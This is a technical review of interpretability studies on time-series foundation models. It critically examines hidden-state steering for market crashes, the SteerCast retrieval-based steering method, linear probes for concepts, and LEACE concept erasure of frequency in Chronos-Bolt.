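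The paper concludes that a unified crash concept emerges with depth. The crashes are more alike than the mixed pairs at every layer shown. The last row suggests that trend alone doesn't explain this similarity, because the index had recovered by the end of the 2020 window, but high volatility still could. Without a comparison between two calm periods, it is also unclear whether crashes converge more than other similar series do.

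All four pairs become more similar with depth, which could happen if the layers add a common component to every state. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding (0, 3) to both raises it to 0.8. The values of 0.741 and 0.684 contradict the poster by Sanyal and colleagues, which describes calm and crash as increasingly orthogonal in deeper layers.

The case for a specifically financial concept also depends on the model's training data. *time2time* asks what a TSFM learns from decades of market data, but Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues trained Toto on server-monitoring data, open datasets and synthetic series. Although the open datasets may include some market prices, Toto could have learned from server metrics to represent sudden falls.

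### A transplant with known answers

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, ran a related experiment with several of the missing controls. They used synthetic series in which each value depends on an earlier one. In the simplest case,

x_t = s · a · x_(t−1) + noise

where s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, high values tend to come before high values, and with s = −1, before low ones. Both kinds of series have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no trend, so a donor cannot succeed merely because it falls or fluctuates more. The ideal forecast is also known. If a = 0.3 and the last value is 2, it is 0.6 under one rule and −0.6 under the other.

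Dai and colleagues gave the model 96 values that left the rule uncertain, then added a vector to some of its hidden states. This vector was the average difference between the hidden states for four donor series when the model saw 512 values of history and when it saw only the last 96. The table gives the error against the ideal forecast, relative to a naive forecast.

| Model | No transplant | Same rule | Opposite rule | Random vector | Shuffled history |
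|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.268 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.287 | 0.291 |

In TimesFM-2.5, donors with the right rule reduced the error and donors with the wrong rule increased it, which is good evidence that the states carried information about the rule. Shuffling the donors' earlier values destroys most of the evidence for the rule, yet nearly half of the improvement remained. Without this control, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the rule.

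The same transplant did not improve Chronos-2 overall. But in a second experiment, the researchers gave the model the full history, replaced the chosen states with their short-history versions, and then added the donor vector. Adding the vector reduced the error by 6% compared with the replacement alone.

### Severity and the length of the vector

Sanyal and colleagues also claim that the norm (the length) of the latent vector tracks the severity of a crash. For real events, their evidence comes from three crashes. When they transplanted statistics between crashes, those from 2000 produced steeper declines than those from 2008, while those from 2020 made the decline milder. But the paper reports no norms, and neither the forecasts nor cosine similarity, which ignores length, measures them. Even if the norms matched the authors' ranking, three events can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated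 quantity would match it one time in six.

The 2020 result has a simpler explanation. The index fell in February and March, then rose above its starting level by early June. Toto's second patch for this window begins around the start of April, so it covers almost only the recovery. A donor that ends with a two-month rise should produce a milder decline even if the model represents only trends.

Normalisation also limits what the network can represent about a crash's severity. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove that a model that standardises its input and reverses this at the output satisfies f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b for any a > 0. A crash from 4,000 to 3,000 and the same crash stretched to end at 2,000 therefore give the network identical inputs. In their tests on real traffic data, TimesFM followed the formula almost exactly and Chronos-2 deviated by at most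 0.78%. Toto 1.0 uses running statistics much as TimesFM does, so its hidden states should reflect a crash's shape but not its depth. Chronos-T5's scaling, however, preserves the depth of a fall relative to the average level.

The synthetic experiment tested more levels of severity, but it has the same problem with trend. Toto's forecasts fell further and its prediction intervals widened as Sanyal and colleagues raised the donor's severity from 0.2 to 1.0 and 2.0. Under their formulas, a typical price path falls by about 5%, 37% and 77% over the 256 days at these settings. The average fall in the logarithm of the price is about 1.9, 3.1 and 4.4 times the standard deviation of its random variation, so even after normalisation, a more severe donor looks more like a clean downward line. Toto's response does increase with severity, but the model could be responding to how clear the trend is.

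### Using a transplant as a stress test

Sanyal and colleagues suggest that analysts could use transplants to estimate the impact of historic shocks on present conditions. The 2008 crash did not happen in 2017, so there is no outcome with which to check such a forecast. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) shows what a check requires. It defines the what-if error as

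‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / ‖Δy‖

where Δŷ is the change in the forecast and Δy the true change in the outcome. An error of 0 is perfect, and predicting no change scores 1. If the true change is (−10, −20) and the forecast changes by (−5, −10), the error is 0.5. If it changes by (5, 10), the shift is just as large but the error is 1.5. For a transplanted historical crash, Δy does not exist.

The size of the predicted fall is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the recipient's scale. An output two standard deviations lower means a 30% fall in a crash series whose standard deviation is 15% of its level, but only a 4% fall in a calm series whose standard deviation is 2%, so the transplanted forecast could badly understate the risk. The timing is uncertain too, because the donor's hidden states encode a market that has already been through months of turmoil. The forecast may therefore represent the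 aftermath of a crash, while a bank usually wants to know what happens when one begins.

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues that a stress test needs an explicit operation, parameters that a domain expert can interpret, a target and a measurable level of difficulty. Transplantation provides the operation, but its parameters in Toto are 768 means and 768 standard deviations, and an analyst who wants a 20% fall over two weeks has no way to set them.

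Some newer TSFMs let users ask what-if questions more directly, by supplying future values of a covariate (a second series, such as price, that influences the target). *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this using simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with known effects added. TSFMs, language models and regression baselines improved on repeating the last value by 48–85% when the future event repeated a past one. The improvement dropped to between −7% and 50% when the event went beyond the range of the history. A market crash worse than any in the input would also go beyond that range.

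Giving a model an explicit covariate does not guarantee that its forecasts will reflect the covariate's causal effect either. If a shop cuts prices in quiet weeks, low prices will coincide with low sales, and a model may forecast that another price cut will reduce sales. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, simulated series in which a hidden factor affected both the covariate and the outcome, and found that all four covariate-aware models tested mixed the resulting association into their estimates of the covariate's effect.

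Researchers could score transplants similarly by using the *time2time* generator to supply the missing outcomes. They would simulate a calm history, switch to the crash parameters on the first day of the forecast, and use the CRPS to compare the transplanted forecast with many simulated futures. At severity 1.0, a typical price path falls by about 5% in the first 30 days. A transplant from a donor of that severity should predict a similar fall, and a steady decline or a random donor should score worse.

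## Correcting forecasts with hidden-state differences from similar past cases

*SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to make ordinary forecasts more accurate. Its results can therefore be scored by forecast error, whereas a forecast of a crash that never happened can't be checked. The method finds similar periods in the training data, where the true outcome is known, and computes how the model's hidden states after the true outcome differ from those after its own forecast. It then shifts the present hidden states in that direction. This doesn't require choosing a concept to steer toward, such as a trend or a crash. Across three models and ten datasets, with a fixed input length, steering lowered the MSE by 5.1% on average.

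### Building the database

The method works with decoder-only models that forecast one token after another. In the main experiments, the researchers first fine-tune the model on a dataset's training portion, then freeze its parameters. They treat each variable as a separate series and process every training window x, with its true continuation y, as follows:

1. They run the model on x and average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens. This average is the window's retrieval key, r(x).
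2. They let the model forecast a continuation ŷ of the same length as y.
3. They run the model on x followed by y, then on x followed by ŷ, and record the last token's hidden state after every layer.
4. They store the difference as the window's steering vector:

Δ = h([x; y]) − h([x; ŷ])

Both runs contain the same history, so Δ comes from the difference in their continuations, and a perfect forecast gives Δ = 0. If a model predicted steady sales of 200 a day for a shop but sales climbed to 250, Δ is the difference between the state after a climb and the state after a flat stretch. If the forecast had the right level but placed the weekly peak a day late, Δ reflects the timing error instead.

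Do and colleagues use the last token because only it can draw on the whole continuation. However, its state describes the end of the forecast period, while the method adds Δ from the first forecast step onwards. They argue that Δ summarises the disagreement over the whole period, but they do not compare it with vectors from earlier positions.

### Retrieval and injection

For a new series, the software computes the key r_q and finds the k stored windows with the smallest Euclidean distance ‖r_q − r_j‖. It averages their steering vectors separately for each layer. Then, at every layer and every forecast step, it changes the hidden state h:

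h ← h + λα · Δ̄ / (‖Δ̄‖ + ε)

Here Δ̄ is the average vector for that layer and ε is a small constant, as in the transplant formula. The gate α depends on the angle between the hidden state and the steering vector:

α = b + max(0, m − cos(h, Δ̄))^p

The researchers set b = 0.1, m = 0.1, p = 1.25 and λ = 0.01. α is then 0.1 when the cosine between the state and the steering direction is at least 0.1. It rises to about 0.16 when the two are perpendicular and 1.23 when they are opposite.

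Suppose two neighbours have the vectors (6, 8) and (0, −2). Their average is (3, 3), which becomes about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. If h is perpendicular to this vector, the software adds about (0.0011, 0.0011). No single addition can be longer than 0.0123. This λ cannot be compared with the values Wiliński and colleagues used for their fixed steering vectors, because they did not scale those vectors to length 1.

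Fixing the length keeps the steering small but discards the size of Δ. If the model's forecast for the nearest window was almost perfect, Δ is tiny, yet the software scales it up to the same length as the vector from a serious error. Neighbours can also disagree. For example, the vectors (10, 0) and (−10, 0.2) average to (0, 0.1), which the software scales to (0, 1), a direction barely present in either.

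*Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran et al., 2025) had already used steering vectors retrieved from a similar memory to change the style and safety of language models. *TS-RAG* (2025) also combines retrieved futures with a TSFM's internal representation, but it uses an extra module that has to be trained.

### Does retrieval use only training data?

Do and colleagues split each series chronologically into training, validation and test portions, with the last 20% used for testing. The database contains only training windows, and the validation portion separates them from the test set, so no stored continuation overlaps with the values to be forecast. As a further check, the researchers dropped the last 608 training windows, matching the combined length of a 512-step history and a 96-step forecast. With Time-MoE, one of the three models, the error rose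 from 0.342 to 0.343 on one dataset and fell from 0.290 to 0.287 on another. Leakage through retrieval is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

The dataset list in *Time-MoE* (2024), which appears to describe the model's pretraining data, includes three of the ten test datasets: US Births, the Saugeen River and sunspots. It gives 7,275 daily values for US Births, while the version in *SteerCast* has 7,305, so Time-MoE may have been trained on most of the test period. This affects the steered and unsteered forecasts alike, but it means that "held-out" is not strictly accurate for these series.

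Another drawback of taking corrections from the training windows is that the model was fine-tuned on them, so its errors there may differ from its errors on new data.

### Accuracy against fine-tuning and other retrieval methods

The models were Time-MoE, Timer-XL and TimesFM. The datasets covered electricity transformers (four datasets), exchange rates, weather, influenza-like illness, births, river flow and sunspots. For most datasets, the researchers forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead and averaged the errors.

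The main baseline is the fine-tuned model without steering. The researchers also tested two retrieval methods. RAFT (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*) gives a trained forecaster the values that followed similar training segments as additional inputs. RAF (Tire, Taga and colleagues, 2026, in a paper with the same title) places retrieved examples before the input and needs no training.

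The table shows selected MSEs for a fixed history, which is 512 steps for all datasets except Illness.

| Model | Dataset | Fine-tuned, unsteered | RAF | RAFT | SteerCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE | ETTh1, hourly transformer data | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.394 |
| | ETTh2, hourly transformer data | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.488 |
| | ETTm2, 15-minute transformer data | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.519 | 0.513 |
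| | US Births | 1.012 | 0.953 | 0.851 | 0.832 |
| | Saugeen River | 1.150 | 1.139 | 1.106 | 1.124 |
| Timer-XL | Exchange rates | 0.537 | 0.457 | 0.461 | 0.436 |
| | Illness | 2.524 | 2.606 | 2.584 | 2.528 |
| | US Births | 0.704 | 0.629 | 0.608 | 0.620 |
| TimesFM | ETTh1 | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 | 0.476 |
| | US Births | 0.268 | 0.550 | 0.256 | 0.249 |

SteerCast had the lowest error in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. It reduced error by an average of 5.1% relative to the unsteered model, and by 5.3% and 2.7% relative to two other retrieval methods, RAF and RAFT. The median reduction relative to the unsteered model is about 4.3%, because a few large gains raise the average. In the three combinations with the largest gains, the better of RAF and RAFT achieved roughly 80–90% of SteerCast's reduction, so much of the benefit there seems to come from using similar cases and a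 smaller part from steering.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used longer histories for longer forecasts and built a separate database for each. SteerCast was best or tied for best in 25 of 30 combinations. The summary and the detailed results differ for TimesFM. On US Births, for instance, the steered error is 0.538 in the summary and 0.460 in the detailed results.

Steering can also help a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the dataset. On 96-step forecasts, it lowered the error in five of six tests, for example from 0.302 to 0.289 for Time-MoE on ETTh2. The method still needs the dataset's training series for its database, so these forecasts are not zero-shot.

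All these figures come from single fine-tuned models, without error bars, so differences of a few thousandths could depend on the particular fine-tuned model. According to Do and colleagues, repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds would have taken too much compute.

### Which parts of the method matter

The most informative ablation replaces the retrieved vector with other vectors and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. The researchers ran it at a 96-step horizon on a subset of windows.

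| Steering vector | ETTh2 | US Births |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.297 | 0.428 |
| Retrieved for this series | 0.287 | 0.368 |
| Average over all training windows | 0.291 | 0.412 |
| Retrieved for a different series | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| Difference between two random windows' predictions | 0.303 | 0.431 |

The last row shows that not every direction taken from the hidden states helps. Retrieving similar past cases also matters, especially for births. On ETTh2, though, the average vector achieved 60% of the gain even though it is the same for every input, so the model must have a fairly constant error there that a single direction can reduce.

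Steering all layers reduced the error on ETTh1 from 0.407 to 0.394, while steering only the first, middle or last layer reduced it to 0.403, 0.406 and 0.402 respectively. Do and colleagues conclude that the correction is not confined to one depth. But they kept λ at 0.01 throughout, so steering one layer also meant much less steering in total. Raising λ for the single layers would have shown whether this explains their smaller improvements.

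Removing the gate, which fixes α at 0.1, raised the error on ETTh1 to 0.410, slightly above that of the unsteered model, and raised the error on 720-step forecasts for ETTh2 from 0.745 to 0.920. Do and colleagues suggest that uniform steering accumulates errors over a long forecast. However, the gate can only raise α above 0.1, so removing it makes the steering weaker. It is unclear why weak steering should do worse than both stronger steering and none. Much stronger steering, with λ = 0.05 or λ = 0.1, substantially increased the error on all four transformer datasets.

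The best number of neighbours, k, varies by dataset. On ETTh1, the error was lowest with one neighbour and rose to 0.410 with ten. The researchers chose k on validation data. For ETTh2 they chose k = 1, although k = 4 would have reduced the test error from 0.488 to 0.470, which suggests they did not tune k to the test results. For US Births, however, the main reported error of 0.832 with k = 15 does not fit their own comparison of k values, which gives 0.912 for k = 12 and 0.907 for k = 16. If the comparison is right, steering reduced Time-MoE's error on US Births by about 10%, not 18%.

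### When steering did not help

With the fixed history, steering slightly increased the average error in three of the 30 combinations: Time-MoE on ETTm2 and on weather, and Timer-XL on illness. The error can rise more at a single horizon than the average over horizons shows. On ETTh2, steering cut Time-MoE's error from 1.002 to 0.745 at 720 steps but raised it by 25% at 192 steps, from 0.315 to 0.395.

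Steering also depends on finding close matches. When the researchers built the database from only 10% of the training data, the average distance to the retrieved windows on ETTh1 doubled, and the 720-step error was 0.576, compared with 0.473 without steering. In a milder test with 96-step forecasts, excluding the nearest 90% of windows raised the error to about 1–2% above the unsteered model's. The gate does not protect against poor matches because it depends on the angle between the state and the vector, not on the retrieval distance.

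A fixed database can also become outdated, so *FreshCast* (2026) keeps adding recent observations to its memory. But the age of the data mattered little in Do and colleagues' test. At 720 steps on ETTh1, databases from the oldest, middle and newest thirds of the training period gave errors of 0.468, 0.472 and 0.465, all higher than the full database's 0.441.

### Computing cost

Steering increased Time-MoE's running time by 12%, compared with 18% for RAF and 60% for RAFT. Building the database took 14 to 17 seconds for each transformer dataset. Storage is the larger burden, because every training window needs a key and a vector for each layer. The database took up about 5 gigabytes on average for three of the transformer datasets, 17.5 for weather and 39 for a traffic dataset with 862 variables.

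### What lower error reveals about the hidden states

Forecast error is a more objective measure than how a steered plot looks, and comparing vectors is a better control than those in the studies of trends and crashes. The gains show that the difference between two hidden states can transfer useful information about the model's errors from one series to another, but not what that information is.

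One possibility is that SteerCast simply transfers forecast errors, and that the hidden states are a convenient place to add them. Do and colleagues tested this by adding the neighbours' average error directly to the forecast:

ŷ_new = ŷ + β · average(y_j − ŷ_j)

With β = 0.1, the simple correction lowered the error on ETTh2 only from 0.300 to 0.299, while SteerCast reached 0.290. On ETTh1 and ETTm2, every positive β that Do and colleagues tried made the forecast worse. This is some evidence for working in the hidden states. But unlike the simple correction, SteerCast also fixes the length of its vector and uses a gate, so the test does not isolate the effect of where the correction is applied, as Do and colleagues acknowledge.

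Better corrections to the output do improve forecasts. *ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to combine similar past cases with the current forecast, and adds a second correction learned from the model's past errors. It never uses the TSFM's hidden states, yet it lowered the MSE in all 45 combinations of five models and nine datasets, by 9.26% on average. This figure is not directly comparable with SteerCast's 5.1%, because the five models were not fine-tuned and ECHO keeps learning from new outcomes during the test period. But ECHO shows that retrieval can improve forecasts without access to representations, so better forecasts are weak evidence about what a model represents.

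A vector that corrects errors also doesn't have to match a concept a person could name. One neighbour's vector may combine a higher level, an earlier peak and a smaller amplitude, and averaging several neighbours mixes them further. Do and colleagues do not label their vectors or compare them with directions for trend or periodicity. When they steered ETTh2 forecasts with a database built from ETTh1, the error was 0.499, against 0.488 with the proper database and 0.537 without steering. Most of the correction is therefore shared between the two datasets, but the shared part could address a general bias in level, a tendency to underestimate daily peaks, or something else.

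Weather researchers have instead started from a known concept, wind speed. Aurora, a weather foundation model, underestimates the wind speeds of cyclones. In *Guiding the Forecast*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) identified features associated with wind speed in Aurora's hidden states and shifted them. They report significantly lower wind-speed errors without a loss of accuracy in the storms' tracks. Measuring track accuracy helps show whether the change is specific to wind speed.

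Even then, a simple correction to the forecast may work as well. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) compares changes to labelled features with equally strong changes in random directions, and with a baseline that adds the average pressure error from the other storms to each forecast. A similar baseline for SteerCast would add the model's average training error at each forecast step. Comparing SteerCast with this baseline would show how much of the average vector's gain on ETTh2 is an ordinary bias correction.

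A researcher could test whether SteerCast uses a nameable concept by removing each vector's component along a known trend direction and measuring how much of the improvement disappears. As a control, they could remove a component of similar size along an unrelated direction. The steered states may differ from those the model would compute by itself. In Time-MoE's 720-step forecasts on ETTh1, the distance between steered and unsteered states grew from 3.3% to 27.7% of the unsteered state's length. The share of steered states within the region that contains 95% of training states fell only from 95.6% to 93.4%, but this region is a broad ellipsoid, and a state can lie inside it without resembling any that a real series produces. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) found that even edits that produce the correct forecast can align only weakly with the hidden-state changes that a real change in the input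 causes.

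## Which properties linear probes recover, and what erasing frequency does to Chronos-Bolt

In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), Pandey and colleagues trained linear probes to detect seven concepts in the hidden states of successive layers of MOMENT and Chronos. The probes found trends and level shifts in early layers, but frequency was among the hardest concepts to recover at any depth. This seems to conflict with a later study of Chronos-Bolt, in which probes identified frequency bands almost perfectly. The researchers in that study also erased the band from the hidden states and measured the effect on forecasts.

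### Seven concepts and their parameters

Pandey and colleagues generated synthetic series for each concept. In the formulas, ε_t is random noise.

| Concept | Formula | Main parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | x_t = φx_(t−1) + ε_t, with φ between −1 and 1 | coefficient φ |
| Level shift | x_t = ε_t before time τ, ε_t + Δ from τ on | size Δ, time τ |
| Random walk with drift | x_t = x_(t−1) + μ + ε_t | drift μ |
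| Spectral | x_t = sum of a_j sin(2πf_j t + phase_j), plus ε_t | frequencies f_j |
| Time-warped sinusoid | a sinusoid on a clock that runs unevenly, plus ε_t | base frequency f |
| Trend | x_t = βt + ε_t | slope β |
| Variance shift | noise with standard deviation σ₁ before τ, σ₂ from τ on | σ₁, σ₂, time τ |

The researchers asked which layers encode each concept, and whether a linear regression can recover the concept's parameters. Recovering a parameter is harder than detecting a concept, since a model can distinguish rising series from flat ones without representing how steeply they rise.

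Normalisation makes some parameters even harder to recover. Pandey and colleagues standardise the trend series before giving them to the model. Suppose a series has 100 steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the series' total rise only from about 3.3 to 3.4 standardised units, but it shrinks the noise from 0.33 to 0.17 units. A probe that tells the two slopes apart is therefore mostly measuring how noisy the line looks. The researchers leave level shifts, variance shifts and random walks unscaled because size is part of the signal in those series. MOMENT's own software standardises them anyway, so its network receives the size of a level shift only relative to the series' overall spread.

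### Why some concepts appear earlier than others

According to Pandey and colleagues, early layers mainly capture local patterns in the values, such as autoregression, level shifts and trends. Deeper layers encode dispersion and the time at which a series changes. Frequencies and time-warping factors are the hardest to recover with linear probes.

The use of linear probes may explain part of this order. The slope of a line is a weighted sum of its values, so a linear probe can recover it with little prior computation by the network. Variance depends on squared values, which the network has to compute first. Frequency also requires nonlinear computation. If a sinusoid's phase is random, its average value at each step is zero whatever its frequency, so no weighted sum of the raw values reveals the frequency. The autoregressive coefficient φ requires nonlinear computation too, but only on neighbouring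 values, which may be why it appears early.

Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, probed some of the same concepts in Chronos-2, MOMENT and a third model, TOTEM. Their probes classified 128-step autoregressive series as containing a mean shift, a variance shift, a trend or none of these. Mean shifts ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 times the series' standard deviation at the weakest to about 3 to 8 times at the strongest. Probes on all three models identified strong shifts easily, as did a classifier given only summary statistics. As the shifts weakened, Chronos-2 kept the highest score, followed by MOMENT, while TOTEM's probe began to mistake mean shifts for no shift much earlier. The summary-statistics classifier also declined faster than the probes on Chronos-2 and MOMENT, so these two models hold some information that simple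 statistics miss, although a baseline designed to compare the two halves of each window might do better.

Choi and colleagues could accurately predict the autoregressive coefficient φ from the models' hidden states, which agrees with the results of Pandey and colleagues. The hidden states changed steadily as φ increased, with no jump at φ = 1, where statisticians separate series that return to their mean from series that wander.

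### When a series contains two concepts

Real series rarely have only one of these properties, so Pandey and colleagues combined concepts in two ways. In a structured composition, they replaced the middle of one series, from 20–40% of the way through to 60–80%, with part of another and shifted the pieces vertically so that they joined up. In a functional composition, they added the two series together at each time step.

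The probes did worse on combined series, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to interference between concepts. They conclude that models localise single concepts reliably but have difficulty representing several that interact. The drop is consistent with this, but both kinds of composition also make the task harder regardless of how the model represents the series.

Splicing can remove the evidence a probe needs to recover a property. Suppose a 100-step series jumps by 5 at step 50, and a sinusoid replaces steps 30 to 70. Splicing then shifts the rest of the series vertically to meet the end of the sinusoid, which removes the jump, so no probe could recover its size. When two series are added, each acts as noise for a probe of the other's properties. If a slope probe normally has an error of 0.1, and the added series moves its output by an unrelated 0.3, the total error is √(0.1² + 0.3²),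 or about 0.32. This would happen even if the network represented the two series separately and added their vectors. A drop in the probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of interference inside the network only if it is larger than the drop for an input baseline on the same combinations.

### Reading frequency from Chronos-Bolt's decoder

The study that succeeded in reading frequency used much simpler series. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) gave the "tiny" version of Chronos-Bolt noiseless sinusoids. They treated the 512 input values as one second of signal, so 30 Hz means 30 cycles in the window. The frequencies ran from 2 to 250 Hz, just below the 256 Hz limit above which different frequencies can produce identical samples.

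The researchers divided this range into a low and a high band, then divided those bands again, which gave seven tasks. In each task, a probe classified a sinusoid's frequency as above or below a boundary. They trained the probes on the output of each of the four decoder blocks and on the output layer.

They scored each probe by how well it compresses the labels. A probe that gives the correct label a probability p pays −log₂ p bits for it, and the researchers always charge it for new examples before training on them. Guessing costs one bit per label. The score, called space saving, is

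SV = 1 − L / L_uniform

where L is the probe's total cost and L_uniform is the cost of guessing. For example, if guessing 1,000 labels costs 1,000 bits and the probe pays 50, the space saving is 0.95. Unlike final accuracy, this measure also rewards a probe for learning from few examples.

In all four decoder blocks, the space saving was close to 1 and accuracy was nearly perfect. At the output layer, average accuracy fell to 95.7%, ranging from 86.1% for the task with the lowest boundary to 99.5% for the one with the highest. In most tasks, the errors clustered around the boundary. When Pagani and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, the space saving was zero or negative, so the probes had not simply memorised their examples.

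A linear probe on the raw values would do poorly on these tasks, so the decoder's states must contain something the model computed. That computation could be simple, because counting how often a noiseless sinusoid crosses zero would solve all of them.

### A cycle that fits exactly into a patch

Accuracy also dropped at a few isolated frequencies, including 32 Hz. Pagani and colleagues explain this by the way Chronos-Bolt cuts a series into patches of 16 values. A 32 Hz sinusoid repeats every 512/32 = 16 values, so one cycle fills exactly one patch. If the first patch starts with 0, 0.38, 0.71, 0.92, 1, so does every other patch, and the model receives the same token 32 times. The same happens at every multiple of 32 Hz, where each patch contains two or more full cycles:

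x[n + 16] = sin(2πf(n + 16)/512 + phase) = x[n] whenever f = 32k

At 30 Hz, by contrast, each patch starts 22.5 degrees earlier in the cycle than the previous one, so the tokens differ and attention can compare them. When all tokens are identical, attention can only average copies of the same vector, so a transformer reduces to an ordinary feed-forward network, as *Zeus* (2026) points out.

This does not hide the frequency completely, because a patch contains one cycle at 32 Hz and two at 64 Hz. But a model that relies on how the phase changes between patches can confuse some frequencies. The phase advances by 0.3125 of a cycle per patch at 10 Hz and by 1.3125 cycles at 42 Hz, which looks the same from patch to patch. This is aliasing, and the model can resolve it only from the shape of the curve within each patch. However, cutting a series into short patches spreads each frequency's energy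 over neighbouring frequencies, an effect that *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) calls spectral leakage.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) finds that models have trouble when a repeating pattern does not line up with the patches, because each repetition is cut at a different point and the latest stretch is harder to match with earlier ones. A 32 Hz sinusoid avoids this problem because its patches are identical, so a model only has to output the same patch again.

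The patches may not be the full explanation for the drops in accuracy either. Pagani and colleagues found drops at 32, 112, 160 and 224 Hz but not at 96 Hz, although 96 is a multiple of 32 and 112 is not. They suggest that positional encoding and nonlinear interactions also play a part. Their sampling offers another possibility. To avoid duplicates, they kept only windows with distinct phases, up to a cap, and the number available is

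512 / gcd(f, 512) − 1

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. An odd frequency such as 31 Hz has 511 distinct windows. At 32, 160 and 224 Hz there are 15, and at 112 Hz there are 31, to be divided between training, validation and testing. The probe therefore had few examples to learn from at exactly the frequencies where it failed, and a single error in a small test group would lower the accuracy there considerably. This does not account for the good result at 96 Hz, which also has only 15 windows, but with such small numbers some variation is likely. Adding a little noise to the sinusoids would allow equal numbers at every frequency and would separate the two explanations.

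### How LEACE erases a concept

To test whether forecasts depend on the frequency band, Pagani and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which changes hidden states as little as possible while preventing linear probes from detecting a concept. *LEACE* (2023) derives the method from a theorem. If every class has the same mean hidden state, and only then, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

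To make the means equal, the method first whitens the hidden states, which means rescaling them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. It then removes the directions that correlate with the concept and reverses the whitening:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ its pseudo-inverse, P the projection onto the directions correlated with the concept, and μ the overall mean. For a concept with two classes, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. The formula then simplifies to

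r(h) = h − s(h)·d, with s(h) = dᵀΣ⁺(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁺d)

where d is the difference between the class means and Σ⁺ the pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix. Wiliński and colleagues steered along nearly the same vector, a difference between class medians. LEACE moves each state along d by an amount that depends on how far the state already leans towards one class.

Suppose high-frequency series have hidden states (t + 1, t) and low-frequency series have (t − 1, t), where t varies between series with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. LEACE turns both into (t, t), so each state moves by 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the class means equal, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1, because it would also remove that coordinate's variation in t, which is unrelated to frequency.

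Erasure can satisfy this guarantee and still leave several kinds of information in the states. If, after erasure, low-frequency states lie at −1 and 1 and high-frequency states at −3 and 3, both classes average zero, but a later layer could still separate them by absolute value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can sometimes rank one class above the other, as measured by AUROC, which compares scores across pairs. For example, if the low-frequency scores are −1, −1, −1 and 3 and all the high-frequency scores are 0, the means are equal, but the high-frequency series scores higher in three out of four pairs. Erasing a two-class concept also does not erase differences within each class.

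An erasure experiment also needs a comparison with random directions, which *LEACE* provides for language models. Erasing the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. In a separate experiment with BERT, an older language model, erasing the part of speech had the largest effect in layer 11, although linear probes recover it best from earlier layers. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where the model relies on the information.

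### Forecasts after the frequency band is erased

Pagani and colleagues erased the broadest frequency distinction, between the low and high halves of the range. They fitted the erasers in order, applying each before fitting the next, because an eraser fitted to the original model may not remove what a later layer recomputes. Then they had the model generate 512 values in steps of 64, feeding each median forecast back in as input. They took the strongest frequency in each output and calculated its root mean squared error (RMSE) against the input frequency.

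| Where the band was erased | RMSE (Hz) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 137.71 | |
| Block 0 | 137.55 | −0.16 |
| Block 1 | 137.98 | +0.27 |
| Block 2 | 138.57 | +0.86 |
| Block 3 | 139.92 | +2.21 |
| Output layer | 134.25 | −3.46 |
| Blocks 0–3 | 139.04 | +1.33 |
| Block 3 and output layer | 140.62 | +2.91 |
| Blocks 1–3 and output layer | 140.75 | +3.04 |
| All blocks and output layer | 140.11 | +2.40 |

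Pagani and colleagues conclude that erasing even this coarse distinction is enough to impair generation. Erasure raises the RMSE by at most about 2%, however, and this increase is hard to interpret because the model already performed poorly without erasure. It continued sinusoids accurately only up to about 25 Hz, became increasingly unstable above that, and broke down completely above 130 Hz. Its RMSE without erasure was 137.71 Hz, close to the 145.06 Hz it would score by always outputting a frequency of zero. Always predicting 126 Hz, the middle of the range, would give an RMSE of about 72 Hz.

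The RMSE is also almost insensitive to errors in the range where the model works. Suppose an erasure destroyed every forecast from 2 to 25 Hz, so that the strongest frequency in each forecast became zero. If all whole-number frequencies count equally, which is consistent with the figure of 145.06, the RMSE would rise only from 137.71 to about 137.79. The increases of 2 or 3 Hz in the table must therefore come largely from frequencies that the model was already forecasting badly. Separate errors for each frequency, or for the range below 25 Hz alone, would show much more clearly whether forecasts depend on the erased direction.

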